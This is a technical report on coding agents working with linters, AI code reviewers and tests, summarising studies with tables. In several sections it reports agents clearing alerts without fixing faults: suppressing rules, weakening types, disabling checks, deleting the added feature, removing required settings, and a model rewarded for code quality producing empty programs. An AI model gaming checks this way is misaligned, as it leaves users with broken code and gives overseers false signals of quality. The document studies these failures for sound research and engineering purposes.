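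Some loops let the agent suppress an alert that doesn't need a fix. In *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), an agent first decides whether an alert is correct, then either repairs the code or suppresses the alert. Its instructions favor suppressing an alert with a comment on the affected line, because a wider suppression could also hide later alerts.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a stricter loop for adding types to old JavaScript projects. Types have no effect when the program runs, so after each edit a hook converts the code to plain JavaScript and compares the result with the original. If the two differ, the agent has changed the program's behaviour, and the hook warns the agent. If the agent can't remove a type error without such a change, it adds a suppression comment that either marks a bug for a person to examine or explains why the code is valid.

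### Rules that people found too tedious

Birgitta Böckeler, of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that agents have changed the trade-offs of static analysis. For *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (Böckeler, 2026), she had agents rebuild an internal web dashboard in TypeScript. She gave them hardly any written guidance on code quality and relied on feedback from tools she calls *sensors*, including ESLint, the type checker and Semgrep.

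Böckeler writes that teams often had linters but used them inconsistently, partly because somebody had to keep the list of alerts short. Many alerts aren't worth fixing, and suppressing them one by one is tedious. An agent can do this work with little effort and can also write custom rules. Böckeler's agent wrote rules about which folders may import from which others. She says she would not have had them in place so quickly without AI, because the tool's configuration is hard to learn. The tools are also more useful now, because they catch basic mistakes that agents make and she rarely would.

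She rewrote some of ESLint's messages to tell the agent how to respond. In the message about `any`, she asks the agent to judge whether a proper type is worth adding and, if not, to suppress the alert and give a reason. For limits such as the length of a file, she lets the agent raise the limit slightly if restructuring the code seems unnecessary or impossible. The rule will then raise another alert if the code exceeds the new limit, which it couldn't do if the agent had permanently suppressed it.

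This mostly worked. The agent broke the import rules a few times and corrected itself after each alert. It also usefully split up long functions, but in the user interface this produced chains of small components that passed long lists of values to one another. Böckeler found the agent's exceptions a good place to start her review.

The exception was the rule on *cyclomatic complexity*, which limits the number of separate paths through a function. The agent often raised this limit, but suggested good ways to restructure the code when she pressed it. She later noticed that she had not written a custom message for this rule, so the agent had no instruction to treat raising the limit as a last resort.

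Her account covers one application and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the loop improved the code. The argument about effort is still convincing, because a model can write a rule or a reason for an exception in seconds. But the reason may be poor, and a reviewer who reads only the exceptions will miss faults that never triggered an alert. Böckeler also worries about an "illusion of quality" and about too much feedback leading an agent into needless restructuring.

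### Warning a model while it writes

Lunghi and colleagues tested whether alerts make generated Python programs more secure. They designed two ways to warn a model while it was still writing. In both, a program that controls the model runs Semgrep after each line and discards any code that Semgrep flags.

In the first method, *Comment*, the model writes a short comment before each block of code to describe what the block will do. After an alert, the control program goes back to the last of these comments and adds another, stating that the model will avoid the problem Semgrep described. The model then continues from there.

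The second method, *Steering*, adds no such comments to the code. The control program removes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and a recommended fix to the model's instructions. The model is instructed to follow the recommendation only if it does not conflict with the task. If the same alert returns, the model rewrites the program from the beginning, because an early choice, such as importing a particular package, may be causing the fault to recur. The model can backtrack at most five times per program.

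The researchers compared these methods with three existing ones and with the same models working without warnings. One existing method, *FDSP*, gives the model a report from the analyser Bandit after the program is finished and asks for several possible fixes. Another, *Self-Refine*, has the model criticise and revise its own work without an analyser.

To avoid marking the programs with the same tools that had guided them, the researchers used a separate *oracle*, an independent means of deciding whether a program is secure, for each of three benchmarks:

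| Benchmark | Tasks | How often analysers raise alerts | Security oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Rarely | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 | Often, but the most common alert contradicts the task | Attacks on the running server |
| RiskyPy | 73 | Usually, because the benchmark's authors chose tasks with flagged solutions | A language model acting as judge |

The best results came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the benchmark most favourable to static analysis. In this table, a "clean" program is one that neither Semgrep nor Bandit flagged.

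| Method | Working and secure | Working | Working and clean | Tokens, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 96.3% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 77.6% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 89.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |

Steering raised the share of working and secure programs by about 12 percentage points with modest token use. It also broke many programs, lowering the share that worked by 14 points. Self-Refine achieved nearly the same gain without an analyser but used more than ten times as many tokens, so the main advantage of the alerts here was saving tokens.

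The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on only 66% of them. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. That is reasonable support for using the judge, but the engineers' disagreement shows how hard it is to say whether a given program is secure.

No method produced a significant improvement on SecEvalPlus, where the models had few alerts to act on. The two other models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly on any benchmark.

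Whether a warning helped depended partly on how much code the fix involved. When Semgrep flagged Python's standard XML parser, the model could replace it with a safer package that works almost identically. Steering solved this problem more often than it broke the program for both DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model, though only narrowly for Qwen. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the code around it. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while the larger Qwen model solved 2 of 63 and broke 23. A team with a weaker model would do better to send it only the alerts that have a simple, local fix.

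### Fewer alerts without more security

On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues tested four alert-based methods with each of the three models and compared all twelve combinations with unguided generation. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all twelve, but the share that worked and were secure, according to the judge, did so in only two.

The benchmark has only 73 tasks and the judge is imperfect, so the study could have missed some real improvements. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the estimated share of programs that were both working and secure fell in seven of the ten other comparisons. For DeepSeek with Steering, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose by 47 percentage points, about four times the rise in the share that were both working and secure. Anyone who judged the method by the analyser's reports would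 greatly overestimate its benefit.

The researchers call an outcome *Silenced* when the rule no longer raises an alert and the program works but is still insecure. Depending on the model, this happened in 6% to 9% of the cases in which a rule had interrupted the program. In some of these cases, the model may have repaired the fault that the rule described, rather than hiding it, while a different fault remained elsewhere in the program.

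In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found a similar gap with a different loop and four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The loop sent up to three alerts back to the model each round and kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and raised fewer alerts. Kadam compared this with generating four programs and keeping one that passed the tests and had the fewest alerts. Both methods called the model four times.

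The loop was much better than the simpler method at removing alerts. The share of programs in which SonarQube found a security issue was 17 to 22 percentage points lower with the loop. But on measures that neither method targeted, including security tests and live attacks, the loop was clearly better in only one of 16 comparisons.

On one security benchmark, the loop still raised the share of correct and secure programs by 5 to 8 points over a single attempt. Choosing the best of four programs raised it by 3 to 6 points, so much of the benefit probably came from having more than one attempt.

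### When the alert contradicts the task

BaxBench tasks require programs to accept connections from every network address, but a Semgrep rule warns against this. In 83 cases, the rule raised this contradictory alert on a task for which the model's unguided program had worked. The models removed the required setting in 79 of those cases, even though their instructions said to put the task first.

Lunghi and colleagues call this *overcompliance*. For DeepSeek, Steering reduced the share of applications that worked from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both working and secure from 38.9% to 28.6%. Successful attacks also became less common, but that doesn't show that security improved, because an attacker can't reach a server that accepts no outside connections.

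These models were writing single files, and an agent that could run the program might notice some of the damage, but it could easily miss this fault. The models typically changed the server to accept connections only from its own machine, so the server would appear to work if the agent tested it there, and the fault would show up only after deployment.

Models don't always remove the behaviour that a warning flags. When another Semgrep rule flagged web requests to user-supplied addresses, DeepSeek kept the behaviour in about half the cases. This was often right, because many of the tasks called for such requests.

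A model may well break working code in response to an alert, whereas a developer who distrusts the alert usually leaves the code alone. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them, and suggest that future systems let a model either fix a fault or justify the flagged code. Removing the alerts is more dependable when a team knows about the conflict in advance, because the models in this study were already allowed to ignore bad advice and rarely did.

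### Repairing violations of project rules

Alerts were much more useful in Wynter's study of pull requests with planted violations of project rules. Three models, all running in the Claude Code agent, tried to repair the 25 faulty pull requests. In one set of runs, the agent worked without alerts and was told to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, it received alerts from CodeAssure that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but not the code for it. The agent could make a second attempt if alerts remained.

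Each model attempted each pull request five times under each condition, which gives 125 runs. In the table, a run counts as a repair only if the violation was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with alerts | Average cost alone | Average cost with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
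| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

The medium model with alerts repaired the code in twice as many runs as the large model without them, at about a fifth of the cost. Alerts helped most with rules that an agent could not work out from the code. Without alerts, all three models repaired nearly every fault visible in the code itself, such as a call that used a function's old name. But they repaired violations of architecture rules in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs without alerts, compared with 35 to 45 with them. Evidently, the models could make most of the repairs once they knew the rule.

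These rates are probably higher than a team would see in practice, because real projects rarely have rules as complete as those CodeAssure had here. Wynter, whose company makes the checker, did not run the projects' tests, so some repairs may compile and still be wrong. However, the agents had no compiler, which made their task harder than usual. Most of the apparent repairs that failed the later check were Rust or C++ code that did not compile, and an agent that could build the project would probably have fixed some of these.

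Wynter also gave Haiku and Sonnet comments from GitHub Copilot's code review instead of CodeAssure's alerts. With Copilot's comments, Haiku repaired 32% of runs and Sonnet 46%, which was not significantly different from working alone. Copilot had access to each project's guides but had no custom instructions, and the agent had one attempt instead of two. The comparison supports giving an agent precise project rules, but it doesn't show how well Copilot would do with the same rules.

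### Removing the feature instead of the fault

An agent can make a faulty pull request comply with every rule by deleting what the pull request added. Suppose a project requires a test for every new command, and a pull request adds a command without one. The agent can satisfy the rule by either writing the test or deleting the command.

Wynter found that agents often removed the feature. Working alone, Fable did so in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. If Wynter had checked only whether the violation was gone, Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45% and ranked above Sonnet instead of slightly below it.

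These agents received no alerts, so they made the 44 deletions in response to a general instruction to fix problems. To find out how agents respond to alerts, Wynter ran CodeAssure with and without a check that warns the agent when it has removed a file the pull request added.

| Runs in which the agent removed the feature (out of 125) | Haiku | Sonnet | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 13 | 31 | 44 |
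| With alerts, but no deletion check | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| With alerts and the deletion check | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary alerts made deletion less common only for Fable. Adding the deletion check nearly eliminated deletion for Sonnet and Fable, and most of the runs the check affected ended in a repair. The check raised the repair rate by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet. The 8-point increase for Fable was not statistically significant, because some of the code Fable rewrote instead of deleting did not compile. The check also raised the cost per change by 13% to 42%, partly because more runs needed a second attempt.

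The deletion check detected only missing files, so an agent could remove a feature from inside a file without being caught. Two of the Python pull requests added a *validator*, code that rejects bad input, with an import that broke a layering rule. In 21 runs across the whole study, the agent removed the forbidden import by deleting the validator but kept the file. The check also missed one run in which Haiku emptied a file instead of deleting it.

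### When the agent stops

An agent working towards a clean report has a reason to stop once it gets one. Wynter included five correct pull requests, and each model had 25 runs on them without the checker and 25 with it. Without the checker, Haiku made unnecessary edits in 16 runs, Sonnet in all 25 and Fable in 20. Fable removed the feature in its other five runs. With the checker, which reported nothing to fix, no agent changed the code in any of the 75 runs.

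Part of this difference comes from the instructions. The agent working alone had to look for problems, and probably took the request as a hint that there were some. The agent with the checker only had to fix the alerts it received. The results don't show whether an agent with the broader instruction would also hold back after a clean report.

A clean report can also lead an agent to stop too soon. In the Python pull request where CodeAssure reported only one of four broken calls, the calls lacked a newly required argument. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed the reported call and stopped. The checker then reported nothing more, although three calls were still broken. Without the checker, Haiku fixed the whole problem every time. The larger models avoided the mistake by giving the new argument a default value, which made all four calls valid again.

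CodeAssure now reports all four calls, but no checker finds everything. Wynter suggests telling the agent to look for related problems beyond those reported. The study did not test this instruction, which might bring back some of the needless edits.

### Five ways to clear an alert

In all these loops, the agent's target is a report without alerts. The missing `await` in the shop's checkout code shows how differently an agent can reach it:

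| Way to clear the alert | Edit | Effect on the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Put `await` before `saveOrder` | The receipt goes out only after the database accepts the order |
| Suppression | Add a comment that disables the rule for that line | The bug remains |
| Weaker type | Declare that `saveOrder` returns `any` | The bug remains, and the rule can no longer check other calls to `saveOrder` |
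| Edited check | Turn the rule off in ESLint's configuration | The bug remains, and the rule no longer reports the same mistake anywhere |
| Deletion | Remove the call to `saveOrder` | Customers get receipts for orders that the shop never saved |

The rule about promises raises no alert after any of these edits, though another rule may flag the new `any`. Only the first edit fixes the fault, and the last makes the program worse.

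Researchers have measured some of these responses much better than others. Wynter measured how often repair and deletion each followed an alert. Lee and colleagues studied weaker types by counting the `any` types that agents add, but their count doesn't show how often an alert prompted one.

The evidence on suppressions and edited checks comes mainly from practice. Böckeler describes an agent that suppressed alerts and raised limits, but she had invited it to do both. *CodeCureAgent* and *AgenticTyper* tell their agents when to suppress an alert. None of these cases shows how often an agent would do so without permission. Wynter's study could not show whether agents weaken a checker's rules, because the agents could read the rule files but not change them.

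The same problem appears in training. Kadam describes an experiment that rewarded a model for code quality alone. The model produced empty programs or only comments, which scored very well, so the researchers added a reward for correct behaviour.

A loop can include a similar safeguard by rejecting any revision that fails a test. Kadam summarises a study by Blyth and colleagues in which GPT-4o revised its code over ten rounds under this rule. The share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45% to 13%, while the share that passed their tests rose from 37% to 47%. Kadam found that most of the loops without such a rule either made the code less correct or never measured correctness.

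An analyser works less well as the safeguard. Kadam cites another experiment in which a model repeatedly revised its own code. Adding a static analysis check raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules did not detect when the model removed defensive code. In the shop, an agent could delete the line that restricts invoices to their owner while clearing an unrelated alert, and the linter would report nothing.

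## Can AI reviewers check what static analysis cannot?

An AI reviewer is one or more language models that read a proposed change and comment on it. It can detect that a handler returns an invoice without checking who owns it, a fault that a linter has no pattern to match. But in independent tests from 2026, even the best AI reviewers found only about a third of the known faults, so a review without comments is weak evidence that a change is sound.

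### How an AI review system works

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched a system called Code Review in March 2026. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, it handles a pull request in these steps:

1. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem.
2. A further step checks each suspected fault against what the code actually does and discards false alarms.
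3. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.
4. A person decides what to fix and whether to merge.

Code Review never blocks a merge by itself. Its result on GitHub is always neutral, even when it finds a serious bug or crashes. A team that wants to block merges has to write its own check that reads the number of serious findings.

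Teams can add their own requirements in plain English to a file called `REVIEW.md`. Anthropic's example file includes an instruction to check that database queries are limited to the caller's tenant, meaning the customer whose data the caller may see. In the shop, this instruction would cover the invoice handler without anyone having to list every form an ownership check can take. But the AI reviewer may still overlook a query.

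Some systems combine a model with static analysis. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, gives its model the output of more than 25 linters and security analysers, including Biome and Semgrep, according to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026).

| | Rule engine, such as ESLint | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same code, version and settings give the same alerts | Two reviews of the same code can report different faults |
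| Cost | Often seconds of computing | Minutes of computing, and sometimes many dollars |
| Reach | Faults that match a rule | Any fault the model recognises in what it has read |
| Explanation | The rule and the place where it matched | A written argument, which may be wrong |

AI reviewers are much less repeatable than static analysis. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed programs and documents with planted errors. When the same model reviewed the same material twice in separate sessions, only about 52% of the errors found in either review appeared in both.

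Code Review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 per review on average. The delay hardly matters when pull requests wait days for a merge, but the cost might. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied each opened about 44 pull requests a month, and reviewing them all at these prices would cost $660 to $1,100 per developer each month. Their changes were small, so the actual cost would probably be lower, but a team that reviews every update to a pull request pays for each additional review.

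### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all of its own pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. It also flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

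None of these figures measures missed faults. Suppose a month's pull requests contain 100 faults, and the reviewer reports ten of them and nothing else. Every finding is correct, so precision is 100%, but recall is 10%. The 54% figure also leaves out missed faults, because a pull request counts toward it after one substantive comment, however many faults remain.

The figure of less than 1% may understate how often the system is wrong, because an engineer who thinks a comment is wrong can ignore it without marking it as incorrect. An ignored comment would count against the tool under Google's measure, the effective false positive.

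OpenAI's reviewer deliberately gives up some recall. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the company's researchers argue that people stop using a noisy reviewer, so a comment should appear only if it is worth more than it costs:

expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a certain bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another ten minutes. The comment is then worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. A style comment that would save four minutes is not worth posting even if it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five.

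Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it was given only the changed lines. It raised fewer, and caught more critical problems, when it could read the whole repository and run code. In use, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The researchers also report, without giving a number, that fewer merged changes have needed a later bug fix, which comes closer to measuring missed faults than anything in Anthropic's announcement. They warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

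### How many known faults AI reviewers find

Measuring recall requires code changes whose bugs are already known. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) used 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source Python project. The best AI reviewers found about 33% of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1%, although the language models that judged its comments rated 78% of them useful. Rating a reviewer's comments therefore does not show how many bugs it misses.

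Catching 33% of these bugs is more useful than it sounds, because the projects had merged all of these pull requests and any human review had missed the bugs too. The two best systems also found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs. But the test can't show that AI reviewers are better than people, because it leaves out every bug that people caught before the merge.

Newer systems with several agents may do better than the reviewers tested, which were fairly simple apart from Gemini Code Assist. In the simple reviewers, a model either reviewed the change once or also criticised and revised its own review, and the strongest model was GPT-5.2. The bugs and their fixes are public, so some models may have seen them in training, which could have raised their scores.

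Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested AI reviewers on problems that human reviewers had raised. They turned 234 human review comments from 184 pull requests into automated tests. They then gave each AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent and checked whether the agent's revised code passed the tests.

| AI reviewer | Human-raised problems solved | Comments per pull request |
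|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32.1% | 7.3 |
| Devin Review | 24.8% | 7.3 |
| PR-Agent | 23.1% | 2.8 |
| Codex | 20.1% | 1.8 |
| At least one of the four | 41.5% | |

These rates probably understate how often the tools found a problem. About 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code without running it, and such a test can reject a reasonable fix. In one case, Claude Code flagged a database field's length limit as too short and suggested a longer one. The test failed because the human reviewer had asked for a field with no set limit. On the tests that run the code, three of the four tools scored 38% and Devin scored 31%.

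Zhang and colleagues also read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful, so the tools often produced useful comments that the human reviewers had not made. The tools did worst on documentation and design, and solved only 8% to 27% of the maintainability problems. One human reviewer, for example, had asked for a setting to be read the same way as elsewhere in the project. Without the project's rules, a model is limited in the same way as a linter. This may be one reason Copilot's review comments did not significantly increase repairs in Wynter's experiment.

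*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can already replace human inspection. Part of its evidence is that agents went from resolving about 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, to more than 70% by late 2025. But those agents were given a description of each problem. Pereira and colleagues drew their bugs from the same collection and withheld the descriptions, because a reviewer wouldn't have them. Their 33% and the earlier 70% measure different tasks, so the size of the drop has no exact meaning. Still, an agent's success at fixing bugs that have been described to it is poor evidence that it can find them itself.

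### Faster decisions on a million pull requests

An AI reviewer that answers in minutes but misses most faults could speed up a project's decisions without making them better informed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It follows each project as it moved from purely human review to review with language models, and then to review with agents that can look up context and run tools.

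Projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines. Those that used few language-model reviewers but adopted agents quickly fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models showed no significant change.

Review time per line can fall just because changes are larger, and agents did tend to review larger changes in the first two groups. But reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were also less likely to last more than two days. That measure isn't divided by size, so at least some of the speed-up seems real.

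The researchers found no matching improvement in quality, which they measured by counting *review smells*, signs of a weak review process such as a very large change or a missing description. At least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone and in 78% to 94% of reviews that involved AI. The researchers did not count missed faults.

Most of this difference came from a smell called *review buddies*, where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any AI reviewer that runs on every change meets this definition. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI made review worse, and it can't show whether more faults got through.

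More worryingly, in 75% to 95% of the reviews that agents started or shared with other agents, the agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the fix looked very reasonable, and the project merged it. Some of these people may have read the code closely, but Zhong and colleagues could not tell.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

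Adding a second reviewer helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is larger:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

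| Correlation | Missed by both | Faults that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

The second reviewer is still useful at 0.5, since it catches 80 of the 200 faults the first one missed. But the remaining 120 faults are three times as many as a team would expect if it assumed the two reviewers' misses were independent.

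The four tools that Zhang and colleagues tested often missed the same problems, so using all four would help much less than their separate scores suggest. Together they solved 41.5% of the problems, compared with the roughly 69% they would have solved if their misses had been independent. Shared training data may not be the main cause, because some problems are hard for any reviewer and some tests accept only one fix.

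The concern is greatest when the same model writes and reviews the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In it, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI review and benefits if people worry about agents that check their own work. However, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, so the 47% figure doesn't mean that no person looks at the code.

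OpenAI has some evidence on how well a model reviews its own code, because the same underlying model writes code as Codex and reviews it. In tests with known faults, the reviewer found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's code. Authors changed their code after 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests, compared with 46% on those that Codex had written entirely. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. Both differences could mean that the model misses the kinds of faults it tends to write, but the faults in Codex's code may have been harder to find. A better test would have another company's model review the same code.

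Song ran such a test on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently generated, each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models. On the programs alone, the original model was the better reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model. Song also found problems in some of the study's records and excluded one set of reviews. More fundamentally, the errors were planted, so the results don't show whether a model overlooks the kind of mistakes it makes itself.

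A model may also favour its own code, but this seems to be mostly because of style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75% of cases, while two other models chose Haiku's in 63% and 64%. Much of this difference came from Haiku's preference for documented code, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers standardised the style. The study had models choose between two solutions, which is a different task from finding a fault in one.

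Using another company's model to review the code is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will make different mistakes from the model that wrote it. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

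### Models that sort an analyser's alerts

Static analysers and models miss faults for different reasons, so a team that uses both to examine the whole change can catch faults that either would miss alone. Many teams instead use a model to sort the analyser's alerts into real faults and false alarms. This saves work, but the model checks only what the analyser flagged, so it can wrongly dismiss real faults and cannot find any that the analyser missed.

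Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. They collected 433 static analysis alerts about three common kinds of bug. Developers had confirmed 105 of the alerts (24%) as real bugs, and the other 328 were false alarms. Developers took 10 to 20 minutes on average to check each alert.

The best method combined a language model with further static analysis that checked whether the program could ever take the path in the alert. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. The table shows what this would mean for all 433 alerts, under the optimistic assumption that the method kept every real bug.

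| | Before sorting | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 105 | 105 |
| False alarms | 328 | 7 to 20 |
| Precision | 24% | 84% to 94% |
| Time to check at 10 to 20 minutes each | 72 to 144 hours | 19 to 42 hours |

Sorting would save at least 50 hours of work. Across all the methods in the study, the model cost at most $0.12 per alert, or about $52 for the whole set. Du and colleagues describe the best method's recall as high, but if it wrongly dismissed even 5% of the real bugs, about five would disappear from the list. Missing five bugs to save 50 hours may be acceptable when they are minor crashes, but probably not when they are security holes.

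Recall is also narrower than usual here, because it counts only the real bugs that the analyser flagged. It is the share of those bugs that the model keeps.

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that general-purpose coding agents filter out most of the false alarms from security analysers but may also suppress real vulnerabilities. A team can limit this risk by having a person check a sample of the alerts that an agent dismisses. Tencent already has a second person check every alert that a human developer dismisses.

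### Models that propose new rules

A model can also give the analyser information it lacks. A taint analyser's general list of sinks, for example, won't include the shop's own `runQuery` function. A model can read `db.ts`, recognise that the function sends its argument to the database, and add it to the list. The analyser then reports any untrusted data it can trace into `runQuery`, even in files the model has never read. IRIS, a research system, does this with CodeQL.

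*LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that uses a model to propose sources and sinks and to filter the resulting alerts. Its recall fell by 14% without the proposals, and its false positive rate rose by 39% without the filter. New sinks let the analyser find more faults, and the filter removes some of the extra false alarms that come with them.

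Having a model propose rules has a practical advantage over having it review every change, because a person can check each rule once and the analyser then applies it the same way each time, with little computation. This works only for faults that a rule can describe, so the team still needs another way to check whether the agent misunderstood the task.

### The work of confirming findings

Somebody still has to decide whether a finding is real. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. If AI findings are as hard to check as Tencent's alerts, each takes 10 to 20 minutes to check rather than the three minutes estimated earlier. Anthropic's system averages half a finding on pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, so a developer who opens 44 of these a month would get about 22 findings. Checking them would take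 roughly an hour at three minutes each, but four to seven hours at Tencent's pace. Pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines average 7.5 findings, which would take 75 to 150 minutes to check at that pace.

This may help explain why developers like AI review although it hasn't relieved them of their workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But a comparison of how much respondents used AI for review and how much trouble they had with review volume did not support the idea that AI review removes that trouble.

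Respondents' impressions of quality are hard to check because few organisations track *escaped defects*, the faults that reach users. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations did. A team that doesn't record these defects can count its AI reviewer's useful comments but can't estimate how many faults the reviewer misses.

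## Can tests, compilers and proofs replace reading the code?

Tests, strict compilers and formal proofs can replace much of the reading if someone other than the agent has already stated what the program should do, in a form a machine can check. In May 2026, a large test suite let one engineer use agents to translate half a million lines of code into another language in 11 days. Most agent work has no such suite. When an agent writes both the program and its tests or specification, it can build the same misunderstanding into both and still pass every check.

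### Full coverage and a score of 60%

An *example test* runs the code on one input and compares the result with the answer somebody expects. Suppose the shop takes 10% off orders of €100 or more, and members get a further 5 percentage points off any order. An agent writes this function, with prices in whole cents:

```ts
export function discountedPrice(cents: number, isMember: boolean) {
  let percent = 0;
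  if (cents >= 10000) percent = 10;
  if (isMember) percent += 5;
  return cents - Math.round((cents * percent) / 100);
}
```

One test checks that a non-member pays €180 for a €200 order, and the other checks that a member pays €47.50 for a €50 order. Both pass. *Coverage*, the share of the code that runs during the tests, is 100%, because together the tests run every line and try each condition both ways. But coverage shows only that a line ran, so a test that called the function and ignored the result would add as much coverage as one that checked it.

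*Mutation testing* measures whether the tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a *mutant*, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, it has *killed* the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the tests would have missed the same mistake if the agent had made it.

| Deliberate change | Result |
|---|---|
| Start `percent` at 1 instead of 0 | Killed |
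| Give the large-order discount below €100 instead of from €100 | Killed |
| Give it only above €100, not at exactly €100 | Survives |
| Raise the threshold from €100 to €150 | Survives |
| Change 10% to 11% | Killed |
| Give the member discount to non-members instead | Killed |
| Subtract the member's 5 points instead of adding them | Killed |
| Replace the 10% with the member's 5% instead of adding the two | Survives |
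| Round the discount down instead of to the nearest cent | Survives |
| Add the discount to the price | Killed |

The tests kill six of the ten mutants, a *mutation score* of 60%. The other four survive because the tests don't include an order near the threshold, a large order from a member, or a discount that needs rounding. If the agent had replaced the 10% discount with the member discount instead of adding the two, a member would pay €190 for a €200 order, €10 more than a non-member, and both tests would still pass.

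Two more tests catch all four survivors. The first checks that a member's order of exactly €100 costs €85, and catches three of them. The second checks that a member's order of €9.99 costs €9.49, and catches the rounding error.

A person has to interpret the score, because some mutants don't change what the program does. Since prices are whole cents, `cents > 9999` means the same as `cents >= 10000`, so no test can pass on one and fail on the other. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time. Running a five-minute test suite on 1,000 mutants takes about 83 hours, though a tool can cut this by running only the tests that reach the changed line.

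The mutation score also covers only code that exists. If the shop's rule is never to discount gift cards and the agent left out that rule, there is no gift card check to mutate, so the score can reach 100% with the fault still in place.

### Generating the inputs

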